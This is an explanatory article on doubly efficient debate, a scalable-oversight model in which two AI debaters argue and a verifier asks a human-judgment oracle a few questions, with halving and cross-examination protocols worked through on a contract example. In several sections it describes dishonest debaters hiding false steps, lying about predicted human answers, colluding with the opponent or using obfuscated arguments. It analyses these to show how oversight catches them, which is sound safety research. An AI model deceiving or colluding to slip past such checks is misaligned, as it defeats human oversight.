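# Human judgment modeled as an oracle in doubly efficient debate

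## Debate, oracles and the cost of a human answer

Doubly efficient debate is a theoretical model of how people could check an AI system's work when there is too much of it to read. Two AI systems argue over a long computation, and a much weaker procedure settles the dispute by asking a human a few questions. The model is part of research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work their supervisors can't fully follow.

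The motivating example is a company that wants to train a language model to draft long contracts. Training requires judgments of whether each draft is sound, and only humans can supply them, because a contract refers to things in the world and a court ultimately decides what it means. Even small errors matter. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. An expert would therefore have to read the whole contract carefully to label one training example.

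Each expert judgment in *JudgmentBench* (2026) took roughly five minutes, with an estimated value of $16. Fifty-one lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences on outputs written by language models, which took about 242 hours of work valued at an estimated $48,500. Other expert judgments take far longer. Graders for *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, needed over an hour on average for a single comparison.

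A hypothetical contract has 500 clauses. Asking one question about each clause, at the lawyers' rate, would cost about $8,000 and take 40 hours. Clauses can also contradict one another, and asking about all 124,750 pairs would cost about $2 million for a single label. Doubly efficient debate aims to reach the verdict that this exhaustive check would give while asking a human only a handful of the questions.

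### Alice, Bob and the verifier

Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate a question. Alice defends an answer, such as "this contract is sound", and Bob attacks it. They exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, and then a verifier declares a winner. The verifier is a short set of rules, not a person, but it can read the debate and send questions to people. The game is zero-sum, and the idea is to train both systems by having them play it against each other.

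The hope is that the debaters, by competing, will find flaws so the human doesn't have to search for them. If clause 212 is bad, Bob wins by finding it, and a human can judge that clause in minutes without reading the other 499. Nobody can establish whether this works without specifying what the debaters and the verifier can each compute and how much human effort each answer takes. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, provides the terms for this.

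### A machine that can put a question to a human

The Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machine* describes a head that scans a tape of squares, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step the head replaces the symbol it finds, moves to a neighboring square and enters a new state, and a fixed table of instructions determines all three actions. This simple device can run any algorithm, and it gives "time" an exact meaning, the number of steps, usually written T. The machine's transcript is the record of what it writes at each step.

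An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can write a question on its tape and receive the answer in a single step, however hard that answer would be to work out. The oracle, which supplies the answers, is a black box, so the machine gets no information about how they were produced. In this model the oracle stands for human judgment. Formally, it is a function H that takes a question of l bits and returns one bit, yes or no. In a richer version, the answer is drawn at random, since people disagree. The 2023 paper writes the oracle as a script O, but Brown-Cohen and Irving switched to H in a later post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. H is clearer because O also denotes rates of growth.

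In the contract case, the machine is a list of instructions in plain language: go through the pairs of clauses, ask H whether each pair is consistent, and output 1 if every answer is yes. M^H denotes a machine M with access to H.

The model counts a human answer as one step, even though a lawyer takes five minutes to answer and a machine step takes almost no time. The step count measures only the machine's work, and the model counts human answers separately. Since each query uses at least one step, a computation of T steps can call for at most T human answers. It may call for nearly that many, and debate is supposed to reduce that number.

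### P, NP and PSPACE when everyone can query H

Three classes of yes-or-no problems come up throughout this literature. A quantity is polynomial in the input length n if it is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

- P contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a proof, called a witness, that a machine can check in polynomial time.
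- PSPACE contains the problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of tape, however long it runs.

Each class contains the one before it. The conjecture that NP is strictly larger than P is often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*.

If every machine has access to H, the classes become P^H, NP^H and PSPACE^H. Their definitions stay the same except that any step may now be a human answer. P^H covers tasks where the instructions are already fixed, such as checking every pair of clauses. But a task can be in P^H and still be more than people can afford. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clauses, which complexity theory counts as easy, but checking them all costs $2 million at 500 clauses.

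NP^H covers tasks where the AI system has to produce something. For example, a model drafts a contract and adds a step-by-step case that it meets the client's terms. The draft and the case together are the witness, and polynomially many human judgments would be enough to check them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in the conference version of their paper, call such problems "arguably the most important for safety", because a system that proposes a plan and argues for it at length fits this description. PSPACE^H is broader. It includes problems such as whether the first party in a negotiation can force a good outcome whatever the other side does, when the number of turns is fixed and a human judges the final terms. The tree of possible negotiations is exponentially large, but a machine can explore it one branch at a time using polynomial memory.

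Some known theorems fail when the computation includes a black box. Adi Shamir showed in a well-known 1992 paper that a polynomial-time verifier can check any PSPACE computation by questioning a single untrusted prover. His proof turns the computation into algebra and tests the algebra at random points. Nobody can do that to a lawyer's opinion, and the theorem is false for some black boxes. Results that hold with any black box added are called relativizing. The version of Shamir's theorem with two competing provers is relativizing, and according to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), this is what drove researchers toward debate.

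### A debate protocol and its three costs

The formal definition starts with an input x and a yes-or-no question about it. The language L is the set of inputs whose correct answer is "yes". A debate consists of three oracle machines, Alice (A), Bob (B) and the verifier (V). In each round, Alice and Bob both send a message, which may depend on x, on all messages from earlier rounds and on queries to the oracle H. To take turns, each sends an empty message on the other's turn. After the last round, V runs on x and the messages, and outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins.

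A debate protocol prescribes how the honest Alice, the honest Bob and the verifier behave, and it has three costs:

- debater time, the number of steps that an honest debater needs;
- verifier time, the number of steps that V needs;
- verifier queries, the number q of questions that V puts to H.

Only the third involves human effort. The debaters may also query H, but their queries represent predictions of what a person would say, so no person has to answer them.

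The protocol decides L with completeness c and soundness s, where c is above 1/2 and s is below 1/2, if two conditions hold:

- Completeness: if the true answer is "yes", the honest Alice wins with probability at least c against every possible Bob.
- Soundness: if the true answer is "no", Alice wins with probability at most s against the honest Bob, whatever strategy Alice follows.

The definition limits only the honest debater's computing time, so "every possible Bob" includes a Bob with unlimited computing power, and a dishonest Alice can be just as powerful. A debater with modest resources and a true claim must still beat an opponent who can search through every possible lie. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present this as a formal version of the wish that telling the truth should be easier than lying.

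When human answers are fixed and nothing else is random, c is 1 and s is 0, so the honest side always wins. With random answers, c may be only somewhat larger than s, but repeating the debate widens the gap. If the honest side wins 60 percent of single debates, it wins the majority of 101 debates about 98 percent of the time, but this takes 101 times as many human answers.

A claim that debate "works" for some class of problems is not very informative without all three numbers, because useless protocols can easily satisfy the definition. In one such protocol, the verifier ignores the debaters and runs the whole computation alone, querying H whenever the instructions require it. Completeness and soundness are perfect, but the client still pays for 124,750 answers. In another, the honest debater can win only by searching through every possible solution. The verifier may then have very little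 work to do, but no actual AI system could play the honest debater.

Debate is doubly efficient when neither the honest debater nor the verifier has to do much work. The honest debater runs in time polynomial in n. The verifier's running time grows in proportion to the length l of one question and at most in proportion to n, and the number of queries grows more slowly than n and ideally not at all. In the main results, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps for a task that takes T steps to solve directly. For a million-step task, the logarithm (to base 2) is about 20, so the overhead is noticeable but manageable.

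Such a theorem shows that a winning honest strategy exists and takes little computation to carry out, but not whether training will find it.

### From unlimited debaters to a counted human

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, introduced debate as a safety proposal. In the game, two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human decides who said the most true and useful things. One example question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument the agents chose to dispute, not every consideration about every destination. The proposal rests on the empirical claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving, Christiano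 and Amodei acknowledged that this might fail in a given setting.

"AI safety via debate" models the human judge in its theory as an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm, H. This H is the whole judge, who takes in the question and the debate together, whereas the later H in doubly efficient debate answers single questions. A judge who answers alone can solve the problems in P. If Alice supplies one statement for the judge to check, the judge can solve problems in NP. If Bob then responds and the two keep alternating, each further turn adds a level of the polynomial hierarchy, and polynomially many turns reach all of PSPACE.

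The drawback is that even the honest debater is assumed to have unlimited computing power. In one of the 2018 examples, Alice states how many primes there are up to 2^n and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is also false. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and after about n rounds they reach a single number, which the judge tests. This is easy for the judge, but an honest Alice must know the true counts, and the best algorithm that the paper cites takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or around 10^30 for n = 200.

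Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano extended the proposal in 2020 with cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without seeing one another's answers. This further increased the power of debate but still assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In the slides for their conference talk, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras listed what they thought the older model lacked. They wanted a model to account for human judgment being noisy, and expensive enough that each use of it should be counted exactly. They also wanted it to reflect the limited computing power of real debaters, and to let the honest strategy beat any dishonest one, even one with unlimited computation.

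Brown-Cohen and colleagues built these points into the model in a 2023 paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. The term "doubly efficient" comes from cryptography, where Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum had studied proofs that let a client hand a computation to an untrusted server and check the result with much less work than running it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues kept the two debaters from the 2018 model, but limited the honest one to polynomial time and counted human judgments separately. They say the older model has an honest debater with unbounded computation and requires a number of human judgments polynomial in T. In their model, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps and the number of judgments is constant, provided that small shifts in how people answer do not greatly change the result.

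The oracle has since become standard in later work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) keeps it and states its results for a version of NP^H with an explicit time limit, where every "yes" has a proof that a machine with access to H can check in T steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, also start from the need to save human time, but they count the bits of the debate and its input that a judge must read. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, adopt the oracle machine with random answers to study a problem that the three costs leave out. A debater can often win with any of several accurate-enough arguments, and the choice among them can carry information that the verifier never asked for.

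## What the human-judgment oracle stands for and what it is taken to know

The formal definition of H doesn't mention people. H models human judgment only because the user interprets it that way, and the theorems hold even if that interpretation is poor, because they don't depend on where the answers come from. The user first has to decide which sources of answers H covers.

### Whose answers H returns

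Brown-Cohen and colleagues use H for human judgment and any other outside feedback that a system receives as a black box, such as search results, sensor readings and the outputs of API calls (requests to another program). Holland and colleagues keep this broad scope. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the oracle is a large public dataset, and the aim is to check a model's output while looking up very few entries. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) define the oracle more narrowly, as human judgment alone, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.

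The broad scope is convenient because the same proofs apply whether a query goes to a lawyer or a thermometer, but it changes what the query count means. Five queries could be five legal opinions or five web searches, and only the opinions are expensive. Using the count to measure human effort requires either restricting H to people or counting each source separately. Separate counts are easy to add. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used several oracles to track each participant's queries in the computer-checked version of their main theorem.

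The term "human judgment" also does not specify which humans. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the debaters predict what a human expert would have answered, while the conference paper describes asking a randomly chosen person for their judgment. A panel of contract lawyers and a random crowd are different oracles for a question such as "Is this indemnity clause enforceable?" A theorem about H applies to whichever group answers the verifier's questions, so the user has to specify that group.

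### What a question can contain

H receives nothing from the debate except the l bits of the question, so it doesn't get the input, the debaters' arguments or any earlier answers. At 8 bits per character, a question of 24,000 bits can quote about one page of 3,000 characters. Asking "Are clauses 212 and 407 consistent?" is useless because H has no copy of the contract. The question has to quote both clauses and any definitions they rely on.

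The text of a question to H comes from the transcript. At each step t, the machine reads a set of transcript positions called the relevant coordinates, I(t). An ordinary step reads a constant number of positions, but a step that queries H can read up to l, because those bits make up the question. If Alice misquotes clause 407 in a question, the transcript contains an error at the step where the machine should have copied the clause. Bob can point to that step, and the verifier can check a copied character without asking anyone.

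A good query is narrow enough for a person to answer without knowing the rest of the dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example from software, where one AI system writes a large code change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value, and the dispute narrows to a single library call. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can quickly settle which version it runs without understanding the code change, but may have to look it up, so H can draw on facts about the world that aren't in the question.

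A low query count is only impressive when the query length l is much smaller than the material in dispute. If one query could hold the entire contract, the user could ask "Is this contract sound?" and need no debate.

### Whether answers are fixed or random

Fixed answers suit questions on which competent people agree. When answers are random, each query draws a new one, and Holland and colleagues state that the draws are independent even when a question is repeated.

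Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that most realistic uses need random answers. They point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models on people's ratings, already treats the ratings as random draws.

Random answers also change what it means for a task to have a correct answer. The correct answer is "yes" if the instructions output 1 with probability above 2/3, and "no" if that probability is below 1/3. If the instructions only ask one person whether a contract is fair, and people split evenly, the probability is 1/2 and the task has no correct answer in the model. The user would have to rewrite the instructions, for example to ask whether at least 40 percent of people consider the contract fair.

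### What the model assumes about H

H answers every possible l-bit string, even questions a sensible lawyer would decline to answer, and in the basic model it can't reply "I don't know". Each answer takes one step, whether the question is about a missing comma or how a court would read a clause ten years from now. Because the query count ignores difficulty, converting it to hours or dollars requires either questions of roughly similar difficulty or a separate conversion rate for each kind of question.

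H also determines what counts as correct. In the contract example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that "correctness is defined by human judgement". The correct answer to the task is whatever M^H outputs, so H can't be wrong within the model. If clause 212 is bad but people would approve it when asked, the correct verdict includes that approval, and an honest Alice has to defend it.

This makes the goal of debate fairly modest. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving say that training should create the same incentives as it would if unlimited human judgment were available. A debate that meets this standard is as good as an exhaustive human check and makes the same mistakes. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left for future work the risk that debaters will exploit questions that people systematically get wrong.

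Later versions of the theory rely on H in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls it the "ground-truth oracle". Li and colleagues study arguments that split a claim into smaller and smaller sub-claims, and they require H to answer each of the smallest ones correctly in a single query.

H has authority over single questions but no view of the task as a whole. Raters who see two quoted clauses can't tell whether they come from a merger agreement or an apartment lease unless the question includes that information. H also has no memory, so a second answer can't build on the first unless the second question repeats the first answer. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that real human judgment is biased and sensitive to context, and that people have limited attention.

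According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgment as a black box. Looking inside it, as Shamir's proof does with an ordinary computation, would require being able to "read the code" of human judgment. They find that implausible, but think a milder relaxation of the black-box assumption might still lead to better protocols.

The human and the verifier are also separate roles in doubly efficient debate, although informal accounts of debate often merge them. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), by contrast, a person is the verifier and may carry out a check incorrectly. The paper's guarantees therefore depend on how often that happens and how often a check passes a false claim.

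### Predictions and paid answers

The debaters, Alice and Bob, can query H without human effort because they predict its answers from what they learned about people in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't assume that debaters report these predictions honestly. Alice may correctly predict that people would reject clause 212 and still write "approved" in the transcript, so the verifier needs answers from actual people. If predictions alone could be trusted, a single AI system could predict the answers for all 124,750 pairs of clauses and there would be no need for a debate.

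With fixed answers, Alice and an honest Bob can each predict all 124,750 answers, and the verifier has to check at most one of them with a lawyer. The cost of human judgment falls from about $2 million to $16. With random answers, the debaters make even more predictions, because they estimate each probability by sampling H many times. The theory would not save human effort if those samples had to come from people.

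The model makes a strong assumption about the debaters. It gives them access to the same H as the verifier, so their predictions match what people would say on every question. If Alice's predictions were right 99.9 percent of the time, about 125 of the 124,750 answers in the transcript would be wrong. Bob could win by pointing to any one of them, even if the contract was sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may assume AI systems are too powerful, and they ask whether the results would still hold if the debaters had only an approximately correct version of H.

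### Human answers in training and afterward

In training, Alice and Bob start as pretrained models and learn from the verdicts of many debates. When a verdict requires a human answer, the verifier sends the question to a human rater. Bob loses the debate if he makes a false objection, and Alice loses if she makes a false step, provided that the opponent catches it. The debaters can also learn to predict H better from these debates.

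The number of human answers per debate stays bounded as tasks get longer, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that training can scale to arbitrarily complex computations. A full training run still needs many debates. One $16 answer for each of 100,000 contracts would cost $1.6 million, while checking every pair of clauses in all of them would cost about $200 billion.

After training, the two systems still debate, but no one asks a human. The user trusts Alice's output as long as Bob doesn't object. If Bob does object, the user can discard the output or pay a person to look at the disputed step.

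The completeness and soundness theorems rely on a verifier that can put a disputed step to H. That check is gone after training, so the assurance is weaker and depends on what Alice and Bob learned. Bob's silence is good evidence that an argument is sound if training taught Bob to find the relevant kind of flaw, which it may not have done if such flaws rarely came up.

UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* requires good human input and online training in addition to debate. In online training, a system continues to learn while it is in use. Even then, the paper claims sufficient alignment only in low-stakes contexts.

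### A worked example: caffeine and learning

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the model with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan for a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. The plan is the machine M, and the scientific literature is the input x.

| Step of the plan | Mechanical work | Possible queries to H |
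|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for studies on caffeine consumption and learning in college students | Run the search | Is this borderline study about learning? |
| 2(a). Leave out studies with clear methodological flaws | Copy the relevant passages into the question | Does this study have a clear flaw? |
| 2(b). Keep only randomized controlled trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks | Compare the reported design and duration with the criteria | Does this test count as a final exam? |
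| 3. Pool the results with a random effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies | Calculate | None, once the data are in place |
| 4. Use meta-regression to look for reasons why the studies' results differ | Calculate | Which features of the studies are worth testing? |

The paper gives step 2(a) as an example of a query to H, since whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of judgment. The rest of the table is one reasonable way to sort the plan's steps. If H also covers search engines, running the search in step 1 is a query too, though it takes no human effort. The wording of steps 2(b) and 4 leaves some decisions open, even though the steps look mechanical. A user can remove most of these queries by writing more precise instructions, such as a list of the study features to test.

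Suppose the search finds 400 studies. Carrying out step 2(a) by hand would take 400 expert judgments. In the debate, Alice carries out the whole plan and quotes text from each study to justify every decision. She leaves out one study and gives a probability of 3/4 that a person would say it has a clear flaw. Bob objects, so the verifier asks human raters whether the study has a clear flaw. If the share who say it does is close enough to 3/4, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins. The raters don't judge the other 399 studies or answer any question about caffeine.

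A win for Alice means the plan gives the answer she defended, with human judgment filling in the steps that need it. It doesn't establish that caffeine improves learning, because the plan itself can be flawed. For example, this plan doesn't call for a search for unpublished trials, and studies with disappointing results often stay unpublished. Bob can't win by pointing out this flaw, because Alice followed the plan correctly.

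Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version where the researcher only asks the question, and Alice has to write the plan, justify each step and carry it out. The plan and its justification are the witness. The machine M has two instructions: check that every step and its justification are clearly correct, then execute the plan. Bob can now challenge Alice's reasons for searching only published studies, and the verifier can query H about them. This version leaves more of the task open to dispute, but it also relies more on human judgment, because H now decides what counts as a good plan.

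### Computations that people cannot judge step by step

The caffeine plan works as an example because a human expert could have followed it. But an AI system might reach its answer without any steps that a person could judge. The model would then be of no use, because the verifier could never reduce the dispute to a question that H can answer.

Brown-Cohen and Irving respond to this objection in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* with the extended Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. They argue that human judgment and whatever the AI system does are both computations, so there should be a human way of doing the AI's computation that takes at most polynomially more steps.

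They concede that "polynomially more" can be far too much. Their example is a slowdown of n^100, which is already about 10^30 steps for an input of length 2. Much milder slowdowns are also a problem. If an AI system needs a million steps and the human-judgeable version needs the square of that, Alice has to write out a trillion steps. The debate would still need very few human answers, but the honest debater would have to do T log T work, where T is the length of the human-judgeable version, however quickly the AI system found the answer.

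*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* explains that, in the software example, the 2023 protocol would require Alice to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

The Church-Turing reply is also weak because debate needs a reasonably short argument whose steps bear on the user's question, and the thesis doesn't guarantee that one exists. A person can check the arithmetic inside a neural network one multiplication at a time, so the computation does have human-checkable steps. But a complete record of those steps only shows that the network ran correctly, and gives no reason to think that the contract is sound.

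Brown-Cohen and colleagues seem to allow for this in the conference paper. A key limitation they list is that the debaters must be able to produce reasoning that careful human analysis could have judged correct. They add that very powerful systems may perform polynomial-time computations that have no human-verifiable transcript of polynomial length. This is hard to reconcile with the Church-Turing reply unless verifying an answer takes more than retracing the computation behind it. For cases where reasoning that people could judge exists but is too long to write out, Brown-Cohen and Irving extend the model with a second oracle, which represents what the AI systems know and people don't.

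## Checking one step when human answers are fixed

Doubly efficient debate is simplest when the instructions are written out in advance and H always gives the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give two protocols for this case. Everyone has the input x and the code of the machine M. Alice claims that M^H outputs 1 on x, and Bob disputes it. Both protocols reduce a dispute about T steps to a dispute about one step, which the verifier can check directly.

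In the conference version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call these results a warm-up and say they are closely related to classical ones. Cryptographers use a similar idea to settle disputes between servers. If two servers run the same program and report different outputs, there must be a step that they started in the same state and ended in different ones. Ran Canetti and colleagues showed in 2013 that a client with a weak computer can find this step by binary search and rerun it alone.

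*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to neural network training. Its referee narrows a dispute to one training step and then to one operation within it, such as a matrix multiplication. Redoing that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. But the method only works if honest servers get bit-for-bit identical results, and different chips can add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the rounding. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a library that fixes the order. Fixed human answers serve the same purpose in debate, since they ensure that two honest debaters never disagree about what H returns.

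### The halving protocol

A configuration is a complete snapshot of a machine in the middle of a run: the contents of its tape, the position of its head and its current state. If the machine uses S bits of memory, a configuration takes about S bits to write down. Alice begins by claiming that M gets from its starting configuration to one that outputs 1 in T steps. The debate then goes as follows:

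1. Alice states the middle configuration, which is supposed to be the snapshot after T/2 steps.
2. Bob says which half of the run is wrong, the part before this snapshot or the part after it.
3. They repeat this on the half that Bob disputes, then on a quarter of the run, and so on.
4. After about log T rounds, only one step is left. The verifier checks that all of Alice's configurations are valid and that the last step follows M's instructions. If that step is a query, the verifier puts the question to H.

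The rules printed in the paper contain a labeling slip that matters to anyone implementing them. They continue the debate in the half that Bob did not dispute, but the proof requires continuing in the half he disputed.

If Alice's claim is true, she runs M once, saves the record and always states the true snapshot. Whichever half Bob picks, her claim about it is true, so the last step is correct and she wins.

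If Alice's claim is false, at least one half of it must be false, whichever middle configuration she gives. If M really did get from the start to that configuration, and from there to the end, the whole claim would be true. Bob finds a false half by running M from the start of the disputed stretch and comparing the result with Alice's configuration. He picks a false half every round, so after the last round Alice is defending a false claim about a single step.

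Bob reruns at most T steps in the first round, T/2 in the second, T/4 in the third and so on, for a total of less than 2T. By Theorem 5.1, the honest debater runs in O(T log T) time, meaning at most a constant times T log T. The extra factor of log T arises because the head's position takes about log T bits to write, so simulating one step can take that long. The verifier needs O(S log T) time to read about log T snapshots of S bits each.

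This works well if the machine uses little memory. But if a million-step computation uses 100,000 bits of memory, the verifier would have to read about 20 snapshots, or 2 million bits, which is more than the number of steps. The debate would still reduce the number of human answers needed, but it wouldn't save the verifier any machine time.

### The cross-examination protocol

The second protocol avoids this problem by letting the verifier skip most of the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues include this permission in their definition of cross-examination, alongside the questioning of separate copies. With fixed answers, the protocol doesn't need the copies. It has three moves:

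1. Alice writes out the whole transcript of M's run on x.
2. Bob names one step t that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries that this step relies on.
3. The verifier reads those entries and carries out step t, querying H if necessary. Alice wins if her entry for step t is correct, and otherwise Bob wins.

A true transcript has no wrong step, so Alice's entry will pass the check whichever of the T steps Bob names.

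If M actually outputs 0, a transcript that ends in 1 must differ from the true one somewhere. Every entry before the first difference is correct, so the step that produced the first false entry must break M's rules. Bob can find that step by running M and comparing the two transcripts line by line.

Bob has to name a step that is wrong given the entries it relies on. He can always safely name the first entry that differs from the true transcript, but later differences may not qualify. If Alice makes a mistake at step 300 and calculates correctly from there, many later entries may also differ. Those entries follow from what she wrote, so Bob would lose if he named one of them.

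The printed rules leave two checks implicit. The verifier must confirm that the transcript ends in 1, because otherwise Alice could defend a false claim by submitting an accurate transcript that ends in 0. The verifier also needs a way to confirm which earlier entries a step relies on. Without it, a dishonest Bob could name a correct step, point to the wrong entries and make the step look wrong.

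Brown-Cohen and colleagues make both checks explicit in a version for circuits in *Debate is efficient with your time*. A circuit is a fixed network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one. Since everyone knows the wiring, the verifier knows which two values feed into that gate. Bob can also point to the output gate if its value contradicts Alice's claim. For a circuit with s gates, the verifier reads at most log s + 3 bits: log s to identify Bob's gate, one for its value and two for its inputs. With 10,000 gates, that is 17 bits.

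For Turing machines, Theorem 5.3 shows that the honest debater runs in O(T log T) time, as before, and the verifier runs in O(l log T) time. The verifier reads up to l entries, and each entry's address takes about log T bits. The verifier's time no longer depends on how much memory the computation uses. In the million-step example, a question of 300 characters has 2,400 bits, so the verifier needs on the order of 48,000 operations, compared with 2 million for halving.

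### Why one human answer is enough

Both theorems give the number of queries as O(1), a constant that doesn't depend on T. The proofs show that this constant is one, because the verifier runs only one step of M and a machine can query H at most once per step. If the disputed step is mechanical, such as copying a character or adding two numbers, the verifier needs no human answer. Some tasks require at least one query, so one is the best possible bound in general.

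The question can depend on everything that happened earlier in the run, including thousands of other human answers, but the verifier doesn't have to ask about those. If one of them is false, Bob should have named the step where it was given, because he gives up his chance to dispute anything else by naming step t.

### A contract with 10,000 clauses

Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses, and M asks H whether each one is acceptable. M also keeps a running verdict, which starts at "pass" and switches permanently to "fail" at the first unacceptable clause. At the lawyers' rate of $16 and five minutes per answer, asking all 10,000 questions would cost $160,000 and take about 833 hours.

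H would reject clause 6,203 and accept all the others, but Alice claims the contract passes. In the halving protocol, each snapshot can be as short as a position in the contract and the running verdict, provided the contract is on a separate read-only tape. Alice correctly says that the verdict after clause 5,000 is "pass", so Bob disputes the second half. She then falsely says it is still "pass" after clause 7,500, so Bob disputes clauses 5,001 to 7,500. Her next snapshot, after clause 6,250, is also false, and the dispute shrinks to 1,250 clauses. After at most 14 rounds, only clause 6,203 is left. The verifier asks a lawyer about it, the lawyer rejects it, and Bob wins.

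Alice could instead admit that the verdict after clause 7,500 is "fail". But she has already claimed that it is "pass" at the end, so her verdict has to switch back somewhere in the last 2,500 clauses, which M's rules don't allow. Bob narrows the second half down to the clause where the switch happens, and the verifier rejects that step without asking anyone.

With cross-examination, Alice writes down 10,000 answers and 10,000 running verdicts. Bob needs 14 bits to name a clause, since 13 bits can distinguish only 8,192, and a 15th bit to say whether he disputes the answer or the verdict. Suppose H rejects clause 6,203. If Alice wrote that H accepts it, Bob names that answer. If she recorded the rejection but left the verdict at "pass", he names the verdict.

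| | Asking about every clause | Halving | Cross-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Alice writes | Nothing | Up to 14 snapshots | 20,000 entries |
| What Bob writes | Nothing | Up to 14 bits | 15 bits |
| Predictions of H per debater | None | Up to 10,000 | Up to 10,000 |
| Human answers | 10,000 | At most 1 | At most 1 |
| Cost of human answers | $160,000 | At most $16 | At most $16 |

Together the debaters make up to 20,000 predictions so that 9,999 fewer human answers are needed, which is worthwhile only if a prediction costs much less than a lawyer's answer.

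The example treats each clause as one step. A real Turing machine would also need steps to copy the clause into the question. At 2,400 steps per clause, the run would have 24 million steps, and halving would take 25 rounds instead of 14, but the debate would still need at most one human answer.

### When Alice proposes the solution

So far, the contract has been part of the input. Theorem 7.1 covers the NP^H case, in which Alice drafts the contract herself and M can check her witness in T steps. She first submits the draft and any argument for it. The two sides then run the cross-examination protocol on M, which now checks the draft against the client's terms.

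If a good draft exists, an honest Alice submits it and defends a true transcript. If none exists, M rejects whatever she submits, so her transcript contains a wrong step. Bob only has to run M on the draft she submitted, not prove that no draft could work.

Checking still requires at most one human answer. Theorem 7.1 gives the honest debater's time as O(T), but its proof refers back to Theorem 5.3, where that time is O(T log T). The conference paper's overview of results also gives O(T log T).

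Neither figure includes the work of finding the solution, because the theorem assumes that the honest debater already has the witness. Drafting a good contract may be far harder than checking one, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that Alice can do it. A win for Bob now shows only that this draft fails, since a more capable Alice might have found one that passes.

### Why extra computing power doesn't help a liar

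A dishonest Alice with unlimited computing power can try every possible transcript, put the mistake wherever she likes, and make every other step look correct. But she can't change M's rules or H's answers, which together determine what each step should produce. Every transcript that supports her false claim therefore has a wrong step, and Bob's search takes O(T log T) time however long she spent hiding it.

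An unlimited Bob is no better off against an honest Alice. He has T steps to choose from, and all of them are correct.

Here the honest debater only has to redo a computation of T steps, whereas in the 2018 example about counting primes, the honest debater needed the true counts, which took exponential time to compute. This advantage disappears when Alice relies on claims that Bob can't check, as happens in an obfuscated argument.

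Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two AI systems with the same computational abilities, one of which is truthful. These two protocols don't require equal abilities, since Bob can be much weaker than Alice as long as he can run M and predict H. They still depend on truthfulness, because the verifier accepts a false claim from Alice if Bob names a correct step, whether by mistake or because he is colluding with her. Arun and colleagues likewise guarantee that Verde gives the right result only if at least one server is honest.

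The honest strategy wins against every opponent, so the side with the correct answer doesn't need to know how its opponent will play. Game theorists call a strategy dominant if it does at least as well as any other, whatever the opponent does. According to Li and colleagues, training toward dominant strategies is much more stable in practice than training toward strategies that depend on the opponent's choice. This stability is a good reason to prefer these protocols where they apply.

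### What the guarantee requires

The transcript has to be complete, and a human with enough time must be able to check all of it. Alice can't write "clauses 9,601 to 10,000 are standard and acceptable" as a single step, because that line contains 400 judgments and H can settle only one. She has to write a separate entry for each clause.

The honest debater also has to predict H correctly at every step, since a single wrong prediction can lose the debate. If Alice's predictions are right 99.9 percent of the time and her errors are independent, the chance that she gets all 10,000 clauses right is about 1 in 22,000. For a 90 percent chance of a perfect transcript, she would have to make no more than about one error per 95,000 predictions.

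Bob has a similar problem. Suppose he is also right 99.9 percent of the time, and Alice has marked every clause acceptable when one of them isn't. Bob will disagree with her about the bad clause and about roughly ten good ones. If he can't tell which of his predictions are likely to be wrong and picks one of these disagreements at random, he wins about 10 percent of the time. A debater who knows which predictions are uncertain would do better, but the theorems don't cover imperfect predictions.

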